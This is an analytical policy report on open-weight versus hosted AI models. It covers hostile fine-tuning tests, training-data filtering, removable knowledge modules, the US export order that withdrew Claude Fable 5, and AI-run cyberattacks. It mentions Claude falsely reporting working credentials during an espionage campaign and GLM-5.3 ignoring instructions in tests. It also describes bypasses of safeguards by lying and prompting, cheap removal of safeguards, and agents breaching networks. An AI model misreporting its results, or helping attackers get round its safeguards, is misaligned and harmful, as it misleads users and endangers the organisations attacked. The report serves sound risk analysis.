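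The margin in biology was fairly narrow. Modified gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and in July 2025 OpenAI had begun to treat a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. OpenAI could keep that product behind a host's safeguards, which it could not do with gpt-oss. The margin in cybersecurity was wider, but OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with other open models there, so its case depended on the model's poor absolute scores.

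Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already public. They say the results contributed to the decision to publish, along with threat models and available safeguards.

### A moving baseline and a permanent file

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize OpenAI for measuring gpt-oss against "a moving target", under its own internal rules and without outside oversight. They note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability and presented no comparable tests. Each such release raises the baseline the next developer uses to estimate marginal risk.

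This criticism weakens only the half of OpenAI's argument that compares gpt-oss with other open models. That baseline shifts as new models appear, and Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach High without any single clear jump. The High threshold does not change when a competitor releases a model, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether its own model had passed. SecureBio provided some outside evidence but had no power to block the release.

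The comparison may also have overstated gpt-oss's lead over its rivals, because OpenAI modified only its own model. DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models might have scored higher after the same modifications.

The study measured only what OpenAI could get out of the model in mid-2025. The researchers list several reasons why they may have fallen short of the maximum, including small training sets and simple tools. Casper and colleagues call abilities beyond those a developer advertises, which fairly simple changes can bring out, "capability overhangs". The published file stays the same while training methods, the software around models and the data available to attackers improve. If someone finds a much better method in 2027, OpenAI can retest gpt-oss but cannot restrict it.

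Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Zhang also objects that developers often don't say what kind of attacker their tests assume. OpenAI did better than most by stating the assumed attacker's skills and budget, so others can tell when the assumption no longer holds, for instance because computing has become cheaper.

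### Filtering the training data

Tests can stop a dangerous release, but they do not make the weights safer. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attack the defences developers add after training, the best hold for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested how much longer filtering the training data would protect a model. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

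Their filter looked for biology terms linked to possible weapons. The strictest version dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. On one version of a test of weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

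The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid the main rival defence. The hospital in the earlier example would therefore be less likely to undo this safeguard by accident.

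O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" for an attacker who can already run a hundred. Good data may be the greater obstacle, since the weapons-related dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when the researchers put the relevant scientific text in the prompt. An additional defence reduced this ability, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. The models were also small and weak by 2025 standards, and the test measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a plan.

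Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has not reliably prevented toxic language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. In cybersecurity, attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge. Similarly, a filter that removed everything useful to a poisoner would leave the hospital with a model less able to answer the pharmacist's question about dangerous drug combinations.

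OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data too, with less success. It reused filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no substantial difference in biology. Casper and colleagues infer that the effectiveness of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it, but they cannot say which details matter because developers publish so little about their filters. A statement that a developer "filtered the training data" is therefore weak evidence of safety unless it comes with results from a modified model.

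### Removable modules

Filtering forces a developer to choose between a model with virology knowledge and one without it, or to pay to train both. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both from one training run. The work came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of the model's virology-specific knowledge.

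To measure the effect, the researchers found what fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to predict text on a subject as well as the model being tested. They call this fraction the compute ratio. In a small trial on children's stories, the ratio for one topic was 0.61 for a model with that topic's module removed and 0.65 for a model trained without the topic. Neither figure is near zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any subject.

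The team then trained models with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, and producing five versions of the model took a fifth as much training. It worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, which could easily happen with web text. The modular model's ratio on the removed subjects was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had let the unlabelled material through. In models of up to 5 billion weights, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened with size, but Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

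After hostile fine-tuning, the modular models regained about as little of the knowledge as filtered models did, and much less than a model whose developers had tried to erase it after training. But this trial was far milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It used about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth as many, and the researchers expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the knowledge. They also did not test how the method interacts with the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

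The method is attractive for open-weight releases because a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories. No one has shown this with a frontier model. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. In July 2026 it still cited the research as promising for open-weight models, while arguing for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

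### What Z.AI and Concordia AI ask of developers

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 would make tests like OpenAI's a normal part of an open-weight release. In it, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step" and recommend that auditors get full access to the weights. They want developers to plan for modification before training starts, by filtering data and estimating how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because developers cannot step in after releasing the weights.

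Developers would then place the model in one of three zones:

- **Green.** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm.
- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted users, or offers it through an API while it considers publication.
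- **Red.** The model has crossed a line set for a danger such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer suspends the release.

A developer that changes a model's training data, design or available tools should test the affected parts again. Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing each release with existing tools and with the best closed models. Releases that surpass those closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those well below them would need only simplified checks. This benchmark shifts as closed models improve, so a release can trail them and still be dangerous if they have advanced far enough. The red lines reduce that risk to some extent, and the framework also recommends periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend justifies a different threshold.

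Z.AI had already followed part of this approach in August 2026, when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for security testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The framework is voluntary, although some laws separately require testing. It sets no penalty for a developer that skips the worst-case tests, and no outside body has to confirm the zone a developer chooses. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, its likely attackers, the settings in which people will use it and society's defences, so two developers could test the same model and reach different decisions. They also leave open who should be responsible for the harm when someone modifies a published model and misuses it.

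## The US order that withdrew Claude Fable 5

A company can withdraw a model it hosts, and a government with authority over the company can order it to, whereas OpenAI could not have taken back gpt-oss after publishing it. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide in response to a letter from the US Commerce Department. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it remains unclear whether the law allowed it.

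### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

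The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer" of either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

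Anthropic took the order to cover all use of the models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to the letter. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the department could check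 a short list of users.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic still had to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Buying the model through those companies had not protected customers from losing access.

### Two accounts of the bypass

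The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's side. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a co-author of *Untangling AI Openness*, summarises it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to him, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

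Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that exposed routine defensive work and none of the abilities specific to Mythos. When it later gave the same tasks to other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

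If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk, since anyone could get the same help elsewhere without bypassing anything. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description, but it is known only from Anthropic's account.

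The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act before the order. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives pressed Lutnick on this in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when the department had first raised its concern, whether it had shown Anthropic the evidence, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether open-weight models with the same capability remained in public use.

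During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Because Anthropic hosts the model, users had to accept the extra blocking.

### What the letter relied on

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern what companies may send out of the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually regulates by publishing rules and lists of controlled items, but it can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular item, with immediate effect. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

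Lutnick cited a section of the regulations on military intelligence. That section concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order covered every "foreign person", meaning anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd and notes that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models.

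He also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the same statute requires.

Even a letter with a sound basis in those provisions would restrict only exports. The licence requirement in Lutnick's letter refers to exporting, re-exporting and transferring the models, with no reference to prompts or answers. Whether it applied to Anthropic's ordinary customers therefore depends on what counts as exporting a hosted model.

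| Possible export | What the foreign person receives | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | Foreign staff who handle the weights, and anyone sent a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
| An individual answer | Text or code | Users whose answers contain controlled information | Most answers contain none |
| Remote access | The ability to send prompts | Every foreign user | BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR |

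### Weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Showing the weights to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco could therefore count as an export, just as sending them to a laboratory in Toronto would.

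Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But when a model runs behind an API, its weights stay on the host's servers. An export control on the weights would therefore restrict Anthropic's foreign engineers rather than its customers, and some of those engineers might be needed to fix the safeguards.

The United States had already written a control of this kind. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which created a category called 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were public.

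The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would rescind it, but the rule stayed in the regulations. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement itself counted as a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). BIS did not formally remove most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, until 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

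When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, a control on model weights still formally existed, but his department had promised not to use it. Using it would have achieved little, because it covered the weights and not the service that customers used.

The exemption for open weights followed from the general rule that the EAR do not apply to published technology and software, a limit that the *Harvard Law Review* connects to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. A company that kept its weights secret might therefore have needed a licence to share them with one foreign partner, while a company that posted equally capable weights for the whole world would not. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the Diffusion Rule for leaving most open-weight development outside the controls. However, the exemption also has a practical reason, because a licence is useful while someone still controls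 the file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that after publication export controls can work only at other chokepoints.

The *Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic itself could have invoked the exclusion for published material, because Fable 5 was so widely available. That argument seems weaker for a hosted model, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but Anthropic had not given any of them the software.

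### Individual answers

A model's answer does leave the host's servers and reach the user. Rozenshtein notes that the EAR define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software might be controlled technology.

This theory avoids the problem that users never see the weights, but it covers few users. If the hospital pharmacist from the earlier example worked in Toronto and asked Fable 5 about a dangerous drug combination, the answer would contain nothing on the control list. A rule aimed at answers would require the host to recognise and block the controlled ones, as Anthropic's classifiers already tried to do for cyberattacks.

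To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the filters were too unreliable to rely on. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would depend on this factual question, and Sacks and Anthropic disagree about it. The *Harvard Law Review* adds that the letter named the models, not any category of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone build. Answers do not exist until someone requests them, so access to them before then is at most potential.

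### Remote access and the meaning of "release"

Lutnick's order could cover every foreign user only if giving them access to the model counted as an export. For foreign users inside the United States, Anthropic would have to "release" technology to them, in the legal sense, by letting them send prompts.

BIS interpreted "release" narrowly in a 2016 rule, which said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service that the EAR do not cover. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text over the internet and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the source code or the model's design. The *Harvard Law Review* concludes that calling this exchange a release is "a considerable stretch".

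The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by sending it enough questions, access to the model exposes some of what a control on the weights is meant to protect. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this.

The *Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which they mostly cannot. The deemed-export rule covers source code and excludes object code, even though a skilled person can reconstruct source code from object code. If handing over object code is not a release despite that risk, it is hard to see why answering a prompt should be a release just because the model could be distilled. The argument is persuasive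 on the wording of the regulations, and the case for Fable 5 is arguably easier still, because a user who receives object code at least has the program, while a distiller never obtains the original weights and has to train a new model.

The government could not easily have avoided this by using another statute. US sanctions law covers services more broadly, and sanctions on Russia already apply to some cloud services. But sanctions law bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

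Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before the letter became public, found at least a plausible legal framework for it. The *Harvard Law Review*, which had the text of the letter, called the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The *Review*'s reading of "release" looks stronger than Rozenshtein's for ordinary users, though the order was easier to defend as applied to foreign employees who handled the weights.

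### The unfinished bill and the abandoned lawsuit

Congress had already been considering a bill to address this gap. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to people abroad who use controlled American technology over the internet. A House committee approved it 51 to 0 in April 2025, according to Open States' *Remote Access Security Act*, and the full House passed it in January 2026. It had not become law when Lutnick sent the letter.

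Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that existing law did not cover remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think the government already has. The Act might not have settled the Fable 5 case anyway, because it concerns access from abroad, whereas Lutnick's order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

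Commerce has since regulated some remote access in another way. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The licence applies to the chips, so the rule does not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the next company to receive such a letter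 will have no precedent to rely on.

Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggests that negotiating may get faster results than litigation, which is sensible advice for a company losing customers every day. But if companies negotiate instead of suing, the government can use a doubtful power repeatedly without having to defend it in court.

### The power to switch off a hosted model

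The department got Fable 5 withdrawn worldwide in a single evening by sending one letter to Anthropic. That speed could matter a great deal in a real emergency. If someone had found a simple prompt that made Fable 5 break into hospital networks, withdrawing the model would have cut off every attacker who depended on it and given Anthropic time to build a defence. The benefit would be smaller if attackers could switch to an equally capable open-weight model, or to a hosted one that the order did not cover. By Anthropic's account, attackers could have switched in this way in June.

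In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Lutnick's letter largely fell short of this standard. He gave no reasons or end date, and the four members of Congress had to ask him what criteria he would use to lift the restriction.

There were also grounds to suspect that a grudge motivated the order. On 27 February and 3 March, after a dispute over military uses of AI, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order in June. In August a federal judge found the earlier measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and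 baseless'* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim".

That ruling did not concern the Commerce Department's letter, and it doesn't prove that Lutnick had the same motives. The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence that he did not. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, but at the administration's request it initially limited access to a short list of approved partners. This makes it less likely that the government was acting only against Anthropic, but also suggests that access to the best American models had come to depend on informal decisions by officials.

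The next order might be narrower. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. A host that knows which users are foreign could cut them off and keep serving Americans. That would spare many customers, but it might also make such orders more tempting to a government because they would do less harm at home. It would also require all users to hand over more personal data.

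If one imperfect safeguard justifies withdrawing a hosted model, the government's reasoning also implies that an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove, should never be published. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on chip and AI controls, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that he could not see how an administration that took this approach could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. He also pointed out that the United States has no such authority over Chinese developers.

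### Did customers turn to open weights?

No one can recall downloaded weights, so the shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open-weight models. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers abroad to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

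Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who collect these examples in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, deny that the timing was a coincidence. They may be right about the marketing, but developers can't train a competitive model in a day, so Z.AI and Rio must have started work well before the order. Most of the examples come from organisations with something to sell or promote. They show that suppliers expected customers to worry about American export controls, but not that customers switched suppliers.

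Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures measure what people used, but most of that period came before June 2026. The models' low prices and improving quality could explain the rise without the US order. Singapore had also chosen Qwen as the basis for its national model before then.

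To isolate the order's effect, a researcher would need to compare foreign customers' spending before and after 12 June, ideally alongside the spending of American customers, who also lost Fable 5 but had less reason to fear a lasting ban. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no such comparison. A hospital or bank abroad might also keep using Claude while holding a downloaded model in reserve, a precaution that would barely show up in traffic figures.

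## Cyberattacks with hosted and with open-weight models

Attackers can use hosted or downloaded models, and their choice affects who might notice them. In 2025 Anthropic caught a spying campaign that ran through Claude, and its response shows how much a host can do about an attack and how late it may act. A series of breaches at South Korean financial firms a year later is harder to learn from, because knowing which models were involved isn't enough to tell where they ran.

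### Spying through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts that were using Claude Code, its programming agent. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation without human help.

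The group got past Claude's trained refusals by lying about who was asking and why. Anthropic detected the group because the activity went on for so long. It could connect many of the requests because they all came through accounts on its own service.

Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and passed its findings to the authorities. It also updated its detection systems and added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. The warnings may have been more useful than the bans, because a warned organisation can change its passwords and search its network for intruders, whereas a banned group can open new accounts or move to another model.

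Anthropic did not prevent the first intrusions, and closing an account does not recover stolen files. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked. The company did report some unflattering facts, including that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, which made the attackers' job harder.

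A host that can see an attack may still be slow to warn the victim. In September 2026 Australian officials said that OpenAI's agents had hacked a Medicare database holding personal data on most of the country's citizens. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that OpenAI took several weeks to tell the officials and wrote to a generic public email address. OpenAI apologised and changed its rules so that it quickly notifies organisations its agents breach.

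### The breaches in South Korea

The South Korean breaches came to light on 30 September 2026. By 6 October, at least seven financial institutions had lost the personal data of at least 68,000 people, Smalley reports. Eight days later, the Financial Services Commission put the total at 16 firms and about 100,000 records, some with national identity numbers (Park 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The firms included banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses.

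Shinhan Bank said the attack affected about 25,000 customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). The data taken from Shinhan included incomes and loan limits, which would help a fraudster choose whom to call and what to say.

Investigators found traces of ARTEX, an open-source program developed in China for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses. ARTEX uses a language model to automate much of that work. According to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), CrowdStrike, the security firm that had tested R1's code, reported on 7 October that the attacker had used ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and had used Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions.

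The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but did not identify the person. Police were still examining whether one person or an organised group was responsible. President Lee Jae Myung said only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks.

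In the Claude case, the host discovered the campaign and told the victims. In South Korea, the public evidence came from the banks, the regulators and a security company. The authorities found 33 internet addresses linked to at least 12 countries. These addresses identify computers that the attack passed through. They do not locate the attacker or the model, because an attacker can easily route traffic through other people's machines.

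### Where the DeepSeek model ran

DeepSeek publishes models and also sells access to them through an API, so an attacker can either download one or use it through the API. CrowdStrike identified V4.1-Flash, but that alone does not show which of these the attacker did. A different rule might have helped in each case, so the breaches can't count as evidence for or against any particular rule until someone establishes how the attacker used the model.

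| If the model ran on | Who could have seen the requests | Who could have cut the attacker off | What rule might have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own servers | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | A duty on hosts to watch for misuse, if China imposed it or DeepSeek accepted it |
| Another company's model service | That host | That host | The same duty, under the law of the host's country |
| Rented machines | Normally only the attacker | The cloud company, if it learned of the misuse | A duty on cloud companies to check who their customers are |
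| The attacker's own machines | Only the attacker | No one | Only a rule that applied earlier, to the release of the weights or the sale of the chips |

Some commentators treat the breaches as a straightforward case against open weights. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party calls them "an early warning" about freely available Chinese models. But if the attacker used DeepSeek's API, the same attack could have happened even if DeepSeek had never published any weights, and the failure would have been DeepSeek's as a host. South Korea's regulators had some success in 2025 in getting DeepSeek to change how it handled users' data, but asking it to search its logs for an attacker would be a different kind of request, and DeepSeek might refuse.

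The other models make the case even less clear. xAI, the developer of Grok, normally keeps its newest models on its own servers. If it did that with Grok 4.6, part of the attacker's work passed through an American host that could have logged it. Claude Code can be set to send its requests to other companies' models, so its presence doesn't mean that Claude took part or that Anthropic could see what the attacker typed.

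The same security rules for financial firms would have applied wherever the attacker's model ran. By 8 October, South Korean regulators had reviewed 555 firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them. The commission plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable for security, Park reports. Fixing the deficiencies would protect customers whether an attacker used a hosted model, an open-weight model or no model at all.

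### What testers found in GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 worried security researchers before CrowdStrike connected it to the breaches. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, announced the model in August 2026 and published the weights under a permissive licence after a two-week delay for security testing. On 17 September CAISI, the US government's testing centre at NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The previous leader was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It scored 32% on the ExploitBench test and beat Z.AI's previous model, GLM-5.2, according to NIST.

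Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) from start to finish on its own, and had restricted it to trusted defenders. All the targets existed only for the tests.

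| Who ran the test | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for known flaws in a browser component (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: 0% |
| Z.AI | ExploitBench, as Z.AI scored it | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
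| Z.AI | Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Irregular, a security research firm | Simulated attacks with several stages | 3 of 13, at least once each | Irregular's best result for an open model |

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites Anthropic's scores for the two models. On ExploitBench they were about level, with 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts, a difference small enough to be chance. The second test gives weaker support because there were only four successes against six. Anthropic still treats it as a threshold because the previous generation of models had no successes on it.

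ExploitBench figures are useful for comparing models assessed by the same tester, but not for comparing results from different testers. Fifty out of 410 is about 12%, yet Z.AI reported 54.4% for the same model. Anthropic's figure includes only complete exploits, while CAISI also records how far a model gets along a chain of milestones. Z.AI probably gave credit for partial progress too.

Anthropic also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. This is more worrying than the benchmark scores because no one had told the model what flaws to look for. But it was a single trial, run by skilled staff who knew how to set up the task.

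Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.AI, so it gains if customers think open weights are dangerous. But other evidence supports its main finding. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, and Z.AI had delayed releasing the weights because of what the model could do. Irregular's October result, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), also supports the finding, though the model failed at ten of the 13 scenarios. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which gives defenders who want to use it a reason to be cautious too.

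### The price of removing the safeguards

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. If a technique had worked, Anthropic could have blocked it for all users, as it did with the Fable 5 bypass, but Z.AI can block techniques only on its own service.

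An attacker can also remove the safeguards. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200, and the House Homeland Security Committee says "a few thousand dollars in compute". A small criminal gang could afford either sum. In its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars, but that budget was also meant to pay for training the model in new dangerous skills. GLM-5.3 already has strong hacking skills, so an attacker would only have to pay to remove its safeguards.

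In August, Z.AI said it would open its most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users through a "trusted access" programme, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported. Z.AI cannot check who uses published weights, so the restriction could hold after publication only if the company first removed the underlying abilities from the weights. Anthropic's results suggest that the public version kept many of them.

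### How far open models trail closed ones

Supporters of open-weight releases can argue that open models trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. The House committees reject this argument for cybersecurity, saying that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to "remain safely six months behind the American frontier".

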